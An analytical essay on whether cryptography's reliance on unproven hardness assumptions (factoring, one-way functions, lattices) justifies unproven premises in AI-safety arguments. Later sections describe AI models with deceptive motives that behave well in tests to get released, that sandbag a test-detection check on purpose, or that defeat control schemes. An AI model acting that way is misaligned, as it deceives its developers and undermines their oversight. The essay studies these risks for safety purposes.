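# Cryptography's unproven conjectures as a defense of unproven assumptions in AI alignment

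## What cryptography proves and what it assumes

Cryptography is the study of how to keep messages secret, and show who sent them, when someone else wants to read or forge them. The security of almost all the methods computers use for this depends on mathematical conjectures that nobody has proved. One is that P≠NP, which means roughly that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Another is that there is no fast way to split a large number into its prime factors. Banks and governments still use these methods to protect their secrets.

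AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Critics complain that arguments for the safety of advanced AI rest on unproven premises. One reply is that cryptography also rests on unproven premises, and that people are right to trust it. The strength of that reply depends first on what cryptographers do prove.

A small part of cryptography needs no conjecture. In a one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a key, a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender adds each key bit to the matching message bit, writing 0 for 1 + 1. An eavesdropper who intercepts 1011 learns only the message's length, because each of the sixteen possible four-bit messages would have become 1011 under exactly one key, and all sixteen keys were equally likely. Unlimited computing power does not help. The drawback is that the two must exchange the key in private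 beforehand and use each bit only once.

Most users want shorter keys than that, and many need to agree on a key with a stranger over an open line. When the key is much shorter than the message, an eavesdropper with unlimited time can try every key until one produces sensible text, so a cryptographer can hope at most that no feasible computation will find the key. A *hardness assumption* is an unproven claim that no efficient algorithm solves a stated computational problem, except with negligible probability. An algorithm is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over every such power as inputs get longer. Barak (2017) remarks in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography* that essentially every cryptographic tool will rest on unproven assumptions as long as P≠NP is unproven.

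### Rabin's scheme

In a public-key scheme the receiver publishes one key, with which anyone can encrypt, and keeps a second one private for decrypting. Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, built such a scheme out of little more than squaring. The receiver picks two large primes, p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product n. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder on division by n. (Rabin's own function was x(x + b) for a published number b, which completing the square turns into plain squaring.)

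With p = 7 and q = 11, n is 77. Squaring the message 18 gives 324, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 77. To decrypt, the receiver has to find a square root of 16 modulo 77, a number whose square leaves that same remainder. The roots are 4, 18, 59 and 73, and someone who knows the primes can find all four quickly. When a prime p leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4, as 7 and 11 do, raising 16 to the power (p + 1)/4 gives a root modulo p. The result is 4 for both primes, and pairing 4 or −4 modulo 7 with 4 or −4 modulo 11 gives the four roots modulo 77. The receiver needs an agreed mark in the message to pick out the right one.

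Rabin proved that anyone who can find these roots without the primes can also find the primes. For example, 4 and 18 are both square roots of 16 modulo 77, so 77 divides 18² − 4² = (18 − 4)(18 + 4) = 14 × 22. But 77 divides neither 14 nor 22, so one of its primes divides 14 and the other divides 22. The greatest common divisor of 14 and 77 is the first of these primes, 7. Euclid's method finds greatest common divisors quickly, even for numbers hundreds of digits long.

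To turn this into a general proof, suppose somebody has a device that extracts square roots modulo n by any method. She picks a number at random, squares it and gives the device only the remainder modulo n. With n = 77, if she picked 18, the device receives 16, which could equally have come from 4, 18, 59 or 73. If it returns 4 or 73, the difference from 18 shares a prime factor with 77, so she can factor 77. If it returns 18 or 59, she tries again with a new number. Each try works with probability 1/2, so she needs two on average. Rabin put the expected number of steps to factor n at 2F(n) + 2 log₂ n, where F(n) is the number of steps the device takes to extract one root.

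Cryptographers call this kind of argument a *reduction*: a proof that anyone who breaks a scheme could be used to solve a problem assumed to be hard. Steve Weis, a software engineer with a doctorate in cryptography, describes the imagined breaker in Security Cryptography Whatever's *Why do we think anything is secure, with Steve Weis* (2023) as a black box whose workings nobody needs to understand. The method is strong because the proof covers every attack, however it works. Any successful way of extracting roots, including one nobody has thought of, would give a way of factoring, so Rabin did not have to rule out attacks one by one. If factoring is hard, no such attack exists. Security established this way is called *provable security*, and it is entirely conditional on the assumption that the underlying problem is hard.

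Rabin also covered a device that works only occasionally, which a forger could still use by trying thousands of payment orders to a bank until he found one he could sign. If the device succeeds for one value in e, factoring takes at most about 2eF(n) + 2 log₂ n steps; for one value in a thousand, that is some 2,000 times the work of a single extraction. So if factoring is infeasible, forging even a thousandth of all signatures is infeasible too. RSA, the public-key scheme that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had introduced shortly before, had no such guarantee. Anyone who can factor can break RSA, but Rabin pointed out that somebody might find a way to break it without factoring. Nearly four decades later, Barak still listed the RSA problem and factoring among the problems that no known reduction connects.

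### What the proof does not cover

Rabin's theorem concerns an attacker who has the public key but gets no help from the receiver. Rivest soon observed that an attacker who can get the receiver to decrypt chosen numbers is in a much stronger position. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety group, describes this episode and urges the same caution about "provably" safe AI. The attack follows the reduction, using the receiver to compute square roots. The attacker squares 18 modulo 77, sends the result, 16, gets back 4, and can then work out the primes. Rabin had foreseen something like this for signatures. In his scheme, the signer adds a random suffix to each message and scrambles the whole into a number before taking the root, so an outsider cannot choose the number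 whose root comes back. With a 60-bit suffix, it could be any of about 2⁶⁰ numbers.

The theorem was true, but its definition of "breaking the scheme" left out something that a real attacker might do. Later definitions make the attacker's task easier. In the game that Weis describes, the attacker names two messages, receives an encryption of one chosen by coin flip, and wins by guessing which one it was even slightly more often than chance. Plain squaring fails this test because anyone can square both messages and compare the results with the encryption. A scheme passes only if it mixes fresh randomness into each encryption. According to Barak, researchers did not fully understand this requirement until Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's work of 1982. A stricter version of the game also lets the attacker request decryptions of anything except the encryption they were given, the power that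 Rivest had worried about.

A proof about squaring also doesn't cover the machine that does the squaring. Computers draw power and give off radiation while they handle a key, and attackers have used measurements of both to break systems. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of RSA by studying the error messages from failed attempts. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. MIRI cites a signature scheme that Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007 with a four-page security proof. Two years later another team easily broke the scheme, and the proof turned out to contain a mistake.

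### From P≠NP to particular problems

A careful cryptographer can address all of these by strengthening the definition, shielding the hardware, and rechecking the proof, but care can't remove the hardness assumption. If factoring were easy, Rabin's theorem would still be true, but the scheme it describes would be useless.

Hardness assumptions come in different strengths. The weakest in general use is P≠NP. P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP the class of problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed answer. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) gives the example of packing suitcases: if a friend has packed for you, you can easily check that everything is in, while finding an arrangement that fits may take many attempts. Decryption is in NP too, since anyone can test a supposed decryption by encrypting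 it again and comparing. If P = NP, then, an efficient algorithm for decrypting exists, whatever the scheme, unless the key is as long as a one-time pad's. (It might still be too slow to use. According to Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), which described the question as open at the end of November 2026, a proof that P = NP need not supply a practical shortcut.)

Cryptography with short keys requires P≠NP, but nobody knows how to show that P≠NP is enough. P≠NP is a claim about the worst case, that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances. But generating a key means picking an instance at random, and a random instance may well be easy.

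In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds, any of which might be ours. He explained them with a story about a schoolteacher, Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer Grouse can show the class.

Algorithmica is the world in which P = NP or something equally good holds, such as fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP. Gauss can turn any method of checking an answer into a method of finding it, so Grouse cannot stump him.

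In Heuristica, P≠NP, yet every problem in NP is easy on average. Hard instances exist, but they are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss could not solve in a day. Encryption cannot work there, because honest users would need about as much effort to make a key as an eavesdropper would need to break it.

Impagliazzo thought Pessiland was the worst of his possible worlds. Some problems in NP are hard there even on average, so Grouse can easily stump Gauss, but Grouse cannot solve the problems either. If he had a procedure that turned random bits into a problem and its answer, somebody could work back from the problem to the bits and use them to get the answer. Hard problems of this sort are no use for keeping secrets, because a legitimate user has to hold an answer that an eavesdropper lacks.

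Pessiland has no *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to invert on typical inputs. In Barak's formal definition, F is one-way if an efficient algorithm computes it and, for every efficient randomized algorithm A and every constant c, the probability that A, given F(r) for a random string r of n bits, finds an input with the same output is below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. Multiplying two random large primes is a familiar candidate. One-way functions exist in Minicrypt, the fourth world. There, Grouse can pick x, compute F(x) and challenge Gauss to find an input that gives the same value. One-way functions are enough for digital signatures and for encryption between people who already share a short key, but two strangers in Minicrypt cannot agree on a secret while others listen. In Cryptomania they can, so Grouse can arrange with his favourite pupil, aloud in front of the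 whole class, a problem that both of them can answer and Gauss cannot.

If we ignore randomized algorithms, P≠NP rules out the first of these worlds but leaves Heuristica and Pessiland possible. Neither has much cryptography beyond the one-time pad, so P≠NP is not known to be a sufficient foundation for the rest of cryptography. It is a stronger assumption that some NP problems are hard on average, stronger again that one-way functions exist, and stronger still that public-key encryption exists. Each assumption implies the weaker ones, but nobody has proved that any of them implies a stronger one.

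Researchers have made some progress on the gaps. Quanta Magazine reports a result by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass about one natural problem, finding the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. One-way functions exist if and only if that problem is hard on average. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs, with computer-checkable versions, of VP≠VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P≠NP that dates from 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not settle P≠NP, though it led the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson to write that a proof might no longer be far off. Even a proof of P≠NP would not establish that any cipher is secure.

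The gap between Minicrypt and Cryptomania looks especially hard to close. In 1989 Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed that the standard kind of reduction, which treats the one-way function as a black box, cannot produce public key agreement from one-way functions alone. Such reductions can give users only a modest advantage over an eavesdropper. In a scheme Ralph Merkle found in the 1970s, users who take n steps can force an eavesdropper to take about n², and Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody later proved that no black-box construction can do better.

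Public-key schemes therefore rest on particular problems, and cryptographers have to assume the hardness of each one separately. Two examples are factoring and the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x given a prime p, a number g and the remainder of gˣ on division by p. Both belong to NP, but nobody has shown that they are among its hardest members, the NP-complete problems, to which every other problem in NP reduces. There is good reason to think they are not. Every whole number has a factorization, so a factoring problem always has an answer. If deciding whether a logical formula has a solution reduced to factoring, a transcript of the reduction, with its factorizations filled in, would be a short proof that an unsolvable formula has no solution. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class coNP, so NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists consider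 false.

It follows that factoring could be easy even if P≠NP. An efficient factoring algorithm would break both RSA and Rabin's scheme without settling whether P = NP. *Having Faith in Complexity* (2017), a post on the long-running blog Computational Complexity, makes the general point that breaking cryptography does not take "the full power of P = NP". Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a large quantum computer could factor and compute discrete logarithms efficiently, so the assumption that factoring is hard is an assumption about ordinary computers.

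Shor's result is the main reason for the interest in *learning with errors*, a problem that Oded Regev introduced. The problem is to find a secret list of numbers modulo q from many random linear equations, each with a small random error in its result. With the secret (4, 9) and q = 17, for example, 3s₁ + 5s₂ equals 6, but the published value might be 7. Anyone could find the secret by the elimination method taught in school if there were no errors, but each step of elimination combines the errors, and they soon swamp the answer. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest distance between points in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The hardness of random instances thus follows from a claim about the hardest lattices, a step that P≠NP does not provide. Regev's proof does not show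 that learning with errors is as hard as the NP-complete problems. Barak notes that if every problem in both NP and coNP had an efficient algorithm, all the known lattice-based public-key schemes would fall.

The versions in practical use rely on *structured lattices* for speed. These are grids with extra algebraic symmetry, which lets a computer describe them with n numbers instead of n². The symmetry may also help an attacker. In late 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that in theory solves some of these structured problems faster than earlier methods, though it poses no practical threat at today's key sizes. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the company said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

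The evidence for these assumptions is also uneven. Barak considers candidate one-way functions easy to find, and they differ enough in kind that if one fails, cryptographers can turn to others. Public-key encryption has essentially two well-studied families of candidates, one that includes factoring and discrete logarithms and another based on lattices and error-correcting codes. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) attributes the difference to structure: almost any thorough scrambling seems hard to reverse, but only a few highly regular operations let strangers agree on a secret, and algorithms can exploit that regularity. Impagliazzo, writing before lattices offered an alternative, called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". He saw no theoretical reason why factoring should be hard, only that able people had tried for some twenty years to make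 it easy and failed.

### Alignment and deceptive motives

An AI system is *aligned* if its aims, and what it does to pursue them, match what its developers intend. An aim is whatever in the system steers it towards a certain outcome across many different situations, and it need not involve consciousness. Developers of current AI systems train a model, a very large array of numbers that turns inputs into outputs, by scoring its outputs and adjusting the numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They do not write aims into the program, and training selects for good outputs, which more than one aim can produce. A trained model has a *deceptive motive* if it has an aim its developers did not intend and behaves well in training and testing because doing so serves that aim, for instance by getting the model released without further changes. A model that gives false answers out of ignorance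 does not have a deceptive motive.

Anyone who argues that such a model is safe has to infer what testers cannot observe from what they can. Tests cover a limited number of situations, and the model will meet others after release. A model with a deceptive motive could also give the same answers on every test as a model without one. A perfect record therefore supports the conclusion that a model is safe only when combined with a further claim, such as that the model cannot distinguish a test from real use, or that the training method does not produce hidden hostile aims. Examining the numbers inside the model might replace one such claim, but the argument would then depend on the claim that the examination would find a hostile aim if there were one. Nobody has derived claims like these from the mathematics of training. An *alignment premise* is an unproven claim on which an argument for an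 AI system's safety depends. It plays roughly the same role in that argument as the hardness of factoring does in Rabin's.

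## The comparison with cryptography, premise by premise

The comparison with cryptography is the argument that alignment can acceptably rest on unproven premises because cryptography does. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made this argument while defending a proposal that seems at first not to need unproven premises. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) urged people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) that provably meets human-specified requirements. They argued that this is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI, and that advanced AI would soon make the proofs feasible. According to Goldhaber and Omohundro, in *Provably Safe AI*, a larger group set out a broader family of strategies called Guaranteed Safe AI in May 2024.

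As Omohundro explains the scheme, nobody has to trust the AI, because it must submit each plan with a proof that the plan meets the written requirements. A small program called a gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the plan if any step fails. This check is mechanical and takes little computation, even though finding the proof may take great ingenuity. For example, a machine that makes DNA to order might be required to produce only sequences on a safety board's approved list.

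Critics objected that mathematical proofs are about symbols, while the danger is in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used PropCheck to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, which a defective transistor could still have caused to fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about a fifth of the risk to software, so flawless software would leave most of the risk in place.

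Omohundro answered that engineers already follow design rules to build bridges that stand for centuries, and that a computer could prove that a given design follows them. But the rules were made for people who want the bridge to stay up. Someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that obeyed every rule and still fell down. Omohundro agreed that ordinary engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, and gave the example of computer memory. Programmers assume that a stored bit changes only when a program writes to it. But attackers can flip bits by repeatedly reading neighbouring memory cells, and they have used this technique, called Rowhammer, to extract cryptographic keys. A proof about a program could therefore be correct and still give no protection if it assumed stable memory.

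Any proof about a real machine therefore depends on unproven claims about that machine, and Omohundro turned to cryptography for a way to handle them. Cryptographers can't prove that one-way functions exist, so they add their existence as an extra axiom. People who want to prove an AI system safe could add axioms too. Physicists do something similar when they derive the behaviour of a gas from its particles by assuming that particles about to collide move independently of each other. This assumption works very well for gases. Omohundro noted that a sufficiently powerful AI might control matter finely enough to make such an assumption false, though he thought this unlikely.

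Adopting a statement as an axiom does not make it more likely to be true, so a proof that uses it is as conditional as Rabin's. People can also adopt any statement as an axiom, so a developer could adopt "this model is safe" and then prove the model safe in one line.

Omohundro set two conditions that guard against this. He wanted as few axioms as possible, and he wanted standard ones that people can test in many different settings. Having few axioms helps partly because their chances of being false can add up, so someone who is 99% sure of each of ten axioms may be only 90% sure that all ten are true. Everyone whose proofs depend on a standard axiom scrutinizes it, but if it is false, all those proofs lose their value.

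He also had reservations about cryptography itself. He called the assumptions behind public-key schemes dicier than the existence of one-way functions, and complained that no one knows how vulnerable most cryptography in use is to attack by powerful AI, while methods that need no unproven assumptions get little use. He also thought that anyone who cannot put provable bounds on the safety of a system should not expose the public to it. His advice on how to handle assumptions does not excuse a developer for having a bad one.

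### Weak and strong versions

Others could use the same comparison to make a much stronger or much weaker claim. The weak claim is only that being unproven does not disqualify a premise. Suppose a critic holds that no argument for the safety of anything is worth having if one of its premises is unproven. Rabin's argument for his encryption scheme is a counterexample, because it is worth having even though it relies on the unproven premise that factoring is hard. A critic who accepts this example has to give up the rule.

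That is a small gain, because the weak version does as much for astrologers as for AI developers. The claim that the stars at a person's birth determine whom they will marry is unproven too. The weak version also doesn't answer a more reasonable demand that critics sometimes make, which is for a proof that leads from stated premises to the conclusion. MIRI was asking for such a proof when it summed up its own attitude in the words "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." Taken alone, the remark sounds like the rule that Rabin's scheme refutes, but it comes from an article about how much security proofs take for granted, so MIRI can't have been asking for a proof of every premise.

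Cryptographers meet that demand with reductions like Rabin's. Most arguments that an AI system is safe have no such proof linking the premise to the conclusion. Even if a certain training method does not produce hidden hostile aims, a model trained that way might still do great harm by mistake or by pursuing a harmless-looking aim too far. Both the premise and the inference from it to safety are unproven, and the example of cryptography offers a defense only for the premise.

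The strong version is that alignment premises are acceptable because cryptography's assumptions are. It can be set out like this:

1. Arguments for the security of cryptographic schemes rest on hardness assumptions, which nobody has proved.
2. People are right to rely on those schemes.
3. So people can be right to rely on something even though the argument for its safety rests on an unproven assumption.
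4. Arguments for the safety of certain AI systems rest on alignment premises, which nobody has proved either.
5. So people would be right to rely on those AI systems.

Statement 3 follows from the first two and restates the weak version. Statement 5 does not follow from 3 and 4, because statement 3 is only about what can happen and leaves open whether it does happen in any particular case other than cryptography.

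Cryptography itself shows that an assumption isn't justified just because it is unproven in the way that hardness assumptions are. Suppose a programmer invents a cipher over a weekend, tries to break it and fails. The claim that nobody can break it is unproven, like the claim that factoring is hard, but no competent cryptographer would say that a bank should therefore use the cipher. *AI safety mindset*, an article on habits of thought in AI safety, includes a well-known warning that anyone can create an algorithm they can't break themselves, and that the only way to show that others can't break it either is to let the best cryptographers analyze it for years. The article also complains that people who propose to control AIs by setting several of them against each other tend not to work through how the AIs might defeat the plan, and simply imagine them giving up. These people are in much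 the same position as the programmer, but have done less to test their idea.

The weekend cipher and the hardness of factoring are alike in being unproven, and only one of them deserves trust. Something else must account for the difference, and the strong version has to claim that alignment premises have it too. It needs a further premise between 4 and 5:

- 4a. Those alignment premises are like hardness assumptions in whatever makes people right to rely on cryptography.

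Adding 4a makes the argument much better, but whether anyone should accept the conclusion then depends almost entirely on 4a and very little on the example of cryptography. Observing that P≠NP is unproven doesn't settle whether 4a is true. To settle that, someone would have to explain what makes hardness assumptions trustworthy and then check whether particular alignment premises share it. Possible reasons to trust hardness assumptions are that cryptographers state them exactly, that they are usually about a mathematical problem and not the scheme itself, and that capable people have spent decades trying to refute them.

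An alignment premise could also be trustworthy for a different reason. For example, researchers might find a reliable way to examine the numbers inside a model for hostile aims. The AI system could then be safe even if 4a is false. A critic who refutes 4a has therefore shown only that the comparison doesn't support the alignment premise, not that the premise is false or that nobody should accept it.

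The two cases also differ in what a person risks by relying on an assumption. A person who relies on encryption to protect a card payment risks a sum that the bank may refund. MIRI calls a self-improving AGI a "world-critical system", and relying on one could mean risking everything at once. A one-in-a-thousand chance that an assumption is false may be acceptable for card payments but far too high for the AGI. So even if an alignment premise were as well supported as the hardness of factoring, statement 5 would follow only for uses in which a failure would do about as much damage as a failure of encryption.

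### Copying the method

In the methodological version of the argument, alignment researchers should copy the way cryptographers isolate and test their assumptions. This version is closest to what Omohundro recommended. It does not require alignment premises to be trustworthy now, because the method is meant to find out which ones are.

Suppose a developer argues that her model will behave well after release because it behaved well in ten thousand tests. If she works as a cryptographer would, she first defines bad behaviour. Then she writes down her unstated premises, such as that the tests resemble real use and that the model cannot tell the two apart. She tries to show that her conclusion follows from these premises, and if it doesn't, a premise is missing. Finally, she publishes the premises and invites others to refute them one at a time.

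The claim that the model cannot tell tests from real use resembles the game in which an attacker must guess which of two messages someone has encrypted. Outsiders could show the model a random mix of test and real conversations and ask it which are which. If it did clearly better than chance, the premise would be false and the ten thousand good results would be much weaker evidence. A score no better than chance would be weak evidence for the premise, because a model with a deceptive motive might guess badly on purpose.

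Writing assumptions down also helps people remove them. Omohundro's example is a program that searches for the solution to a problem when nobody can predict how long the search will take. It would be better to stop the search after a fixed period and switch to a safe fallback than to assume that it will always finish in time, because the safety of the system would no longer depend on how hard the problem is. Researchers could do something similar on a larger scale by making a table with proposals for safe AI in the rows and their assumptions in the columns. They would make progress whenever they replaced a broad assumption with a narrower one that had better evidence.

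MIRI's article also supports this approach by quoting a comment that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, wrote in 2005. Yudkowsky valued proof in an axiomatic system because, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He did not value it for being certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent. By contrast, if each step of an informal argument has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an argument of ten steps has about a 90% chance of containing no mistake, and an argument of a hundred steps has only about a 37% chance. When a computer has checked every step of a proof, however long, nearly all the remaining doubt is about the axioms and whether the theorem captures what people wanted. Critics then know where to look for errors, which is a large part of what cryptographers gain from a reduction.

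MIRI expected it to be harder to specify what people want from AI than what they want from encryption. Defining a "friendly" AGI, MIRI's term for something close to an aligned one, would require answering philosophical questions, and MIRI remarked that humans are notoriously bad at philosophy. The cryptographers' method cannot remove that difficulty, but it may show which philosophical claim a safety argument depends on.

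### Opposite lessons from the same facts

MIRI and Omohundro began from much the same facts about cryptography but emphasised different things. Omohundro explained how proofs remain possible when some of their premises are unproven. MIRI wanted to stop people from taking "provably secure" or "provably safe" as a promise. It concluded that, all else equal, proofs give people more confidence than they could otherwise have and usefully complement testing, but cannot guarantee that an AI system is friendly. The two positions are compatible, but a reader who remembers only that even cryptography has no guarantees and that unproven axioms are normal could accept a safety argument that both MIRI and Omohundro would reject.

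Some AI-safety researchers go further than MIRI and take cryptography as a reason to stop looking for guarantees. They point out that security professionals try to make systems more secure step by step and do not expect to make every failure impossible. They argue that if even RSA, which protects much of the internet, has no airtight guarantee, alignment researchers should not hold out for one.

The obvious reply is that cryptographers got as far as they did by aiming at rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions. Without that aim, nobody would have known that RSA lacked the connection to factoring that Rabin proved for his own scheme. The researchers who want to give up on guarantees accept that theory has served cryptography well. They answer that encryption is only a small part of keeping information safe, since an employee can lose the key to even a provably secure cipher, and that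 theory has much less to offer in deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. Their second answer is the important one, because it amounts to denying 4a and would be a good reason to doubt the strong version even without the first.

Cryptography came up again in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post whose author hoped to build an AI system just good enough to help with alignment research, and then use it to find better methods. The plan depends on good alignment proposals being easier for people to recognize than to produce. One participant doubted this, writing that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and that anyone who disagreed should look at the history of philosophy or cryptography.

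Another participant thought cryptography showed the opposite, because recognizing a good encryption scheme is easier than inventing one, and recognizing an attack is easier than finding it. The participant thought many of the famous mistakes involved fairly obvious gaps, which people would have tried harder to fill if the work had been easy.

The doubter replied with the example of AES, the standard cipher for people who already share a key. Before designing it, cryptographers had to learn what makes a cipher weak. They discovered, for instance, that an attacker can encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and look for patterns in how the results differ. The doubter guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort as acquiring this knowledge. Cryptographers still cannot prove that AES is secure. If they learned to recognize a secure cipher for certain, finding one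 would be trivial by comparison.

It seems to me that one participant was right about checking an attack and the other about checking that no attack exists, which are very different tasks.

When someone claims to have broken a cipher, others can test the claim by asking for the contents of a secret message. No single test can confirm that a cipher is secure, because that claim covers every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. An alignment premise is usually like the claim that a cipher is secure. Reviewers may quickly recognize a refutation when they see one, but if nobody has presented one, they may still have no good way to tell whether the premise is true.

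Another participant illustrated the problem with invented numbers. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible alignment proposals of a certain length look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. A proposal chosen at random from the promising ones would then have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of working, and selecting further for looking promising would not help. Others raised a good objection to this style of reasoning. The same count applies to proposals that people write, but people do not choose at random from everything that would sound convincing. A convincing appearance is stronger or weaker evidence depending on how the proposal was produced and how hard the reviewers looked for flaws.

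The doubter also said that "cryptography is just easier than alignment" and suggested philosophy as a better comparison, but had a flight to catch and gave no reasons. An earlier comment in the discussion gives one. Turning an informal argument into a formal one is very difficult, and afterwards people still need an informal argument that the formal concepts match the things they care about. Cryptographers have this problem too, as Rabin's definition of a break showed, but "the attacker learns nothing about the message" is much closer to a formal definition than "the model has no hostile aims" is. If alignment is harder in this way, that counts against 4a but not against copying the cryptographers' method, although it suggests that the method will work more slowly.

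### Pointing at someone else's fault

Readers may naturally suspect that the comparison changes the subject. If relying on unproven premises is a fault in an argument, it is no less a fault because cryptographers do it too. Similarly, a driver stopped for speeding does not show that speeding is safe by saying that the police also speed.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the critic of AI safety arguments said. If she said that nobody should ever rely on an unproven premise, cryptography is a fair reply. The person who mentions it is arguing that such reliance is acceptable in cryptography and that the critic's rule must therefore be wrong. He is not admitting a fault and accusing others of the same one. The critic can keep her rule only by concluding that people are also wrong to rely on encryption.

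She might be willing to do that, and she could find some support within the field. Schneier, in *Mathematicians vs. Cryptographers*, reports a complaint by the mathematician Neal Koblitz that cryptographers use the phrase "provable security" far too freely and are generally sloppy about their research. Schneier, himself a cryptographer, could not disagree, though he added that the less rigorous people from computer science tend to produce much more practical systems. Five researchers, including Barak, published rebuttals. But Koblitz's complaint supports only the claim that cryptographers oversell their proofs, not the claim that nobody should use their ciphers. A critic who wanted to avoid every unproven assumption would have to go back to methods like the one-time pad, which are impractical for buying things online.

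More often, the critic has a particular premise in mind. She might say that nobody has given a good reason to believe that a certain training method doesn't produce hidden hostile aims. Replying that nobody has proved that factoring is hard doesn't answer her. She didn't ask for a proof, and the reasons to believe that factoring is hard have nothing to do with training AI models. Here the objection succeeds, and the person who brings up cryptography is changing the subject.

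Someone who trusts her bank's encryption but not an AI developer's argument should, in fairness, be able to explain the difference. She could start by comparing the claims each side has written down. The encryption depends on the claim that nobody can quickly factor certain large numbers, and everyone would agree that the claim had failed if someone produced a method for doing so. She can ask the developer what result would make everyone agree that the training method had produced a hidden hostile aim.

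## How precisely the assumptions are stated

Cryptographers can put the claim that factoring is hard into one sentence: for every efficient algorithm A, the probability that A factors a random product of two n-bit primes is negligible in n. In symbols,

Pr[A(N) = (p, q), where p × q = N] is negligible in n.

Here N is the product of the primes, and the probability is over both the random choice of the primes and any random choices that A makes. *Precision* is how exactly a statement specifies what would make it false. The factoring assumption would be false if, for example, some efficient algorithm factored one in every n³ products, however large n became.

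The factoring assumption has five parts: the attackers, the instances they face, what counts as success, how often they may succeed, and the size parameter n. The attackers are all efficient algorithms for ordinary computers, including ones nobody has thought of. Quantum algorithms are excluded because Shor's algorithm would refute the assumption. The instances are products of two random primes of the same length. If they were random whole numbers, half would be even, and an attacker could find a factor of those at once. Success means producing the two primes, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying.

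The permitted chance of success can't be zero, because an algorithm that guesses a prime at random is occasionally right. The claim also has to refer to the length n, because a program can easily factor any one number if its author has written the answer into it, but no program can hold the answers for every length. Worried users can increase n by choosing longer primes, which makes a little more work for them and, if the assumption is true, far more for an attacker.

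Moni Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) states the claim with numbers instead of growth rates: no algorithm that takes at most t steps factors the product of two n-bit primes with probability greater than ε. Naor called the choice between the two forms a matter of style. That is true for proving theorems, but people who use encryption need the numbers. The growth-rate form only describes what happens as n grows, so it could be true even if anyone could factor the products in use today. Ilango and Lombardi make a similar point about AES in *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity* (2025). Its practical security depends on figures such as the roughly 2¹²⁶ steps needed for the best known attack on its 128-bit version.

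Naor wanted assumptions that outsiders could refute by winning a public challenge, a random puzzle that anyone who knows how to break the assumption can solve with high probability. For factoring, a single random product N may not be enough. If ε is one in a million and somebody can factor two products in a million, the assumption is false, but that person would almost certainly fail on the one N. Naor instead proposed publishing a short random rule that defines a very large set of numbers and accepting a factorization of any suitable one. He called an assumption *efficiently falsifiable* if it has a short challenge whose solution can be checked quickly, *falsifiable* if the challenge may have to be much longer, and *somewhat falsifiable* if the judge may have to run the solver's program to see whether it works. Factoring belongs to the first class and, as far as Naor knew, RSA only to the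 second.

### A deceptive motive in the same form

A developer might want to assume that "this trained model has no deceptive motive". To state this the way cryptographers state their assumptions, she has to specify the same five things.

If the attacker is an examiner who looks for the motive, which is the natural choice, the assumption is that no efficient examiner finds one. That would also be true of a model that hid its motive perfectly. The factoring assumption is only that N's prime factors are hard to find, and everybody knows they exist. The developer needs the motive not to exist, and if it does exist, she is worse off if it is hard to find. The attacker could instead search for a situation in which the model turns against the developer. "No efficient search finds such a situation" is a sensible claim, but it is about the model's behavior rather than its motive.

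She also has to say what is random. A single trained model gives her nothing to take a probability over, but she can make a claim about the training method instead. Training usually starts from random numbers and presents examples in a random order, so repeating it gives a different model each time. Her assumption could then be that the method produces a model with a deceptive motive at most one time in a thousand. This is a legitimate way to specify the probability, but it is expensive to test. A good chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure requires training about a thousand models, and for the largest models even a second full run costs a great deal.

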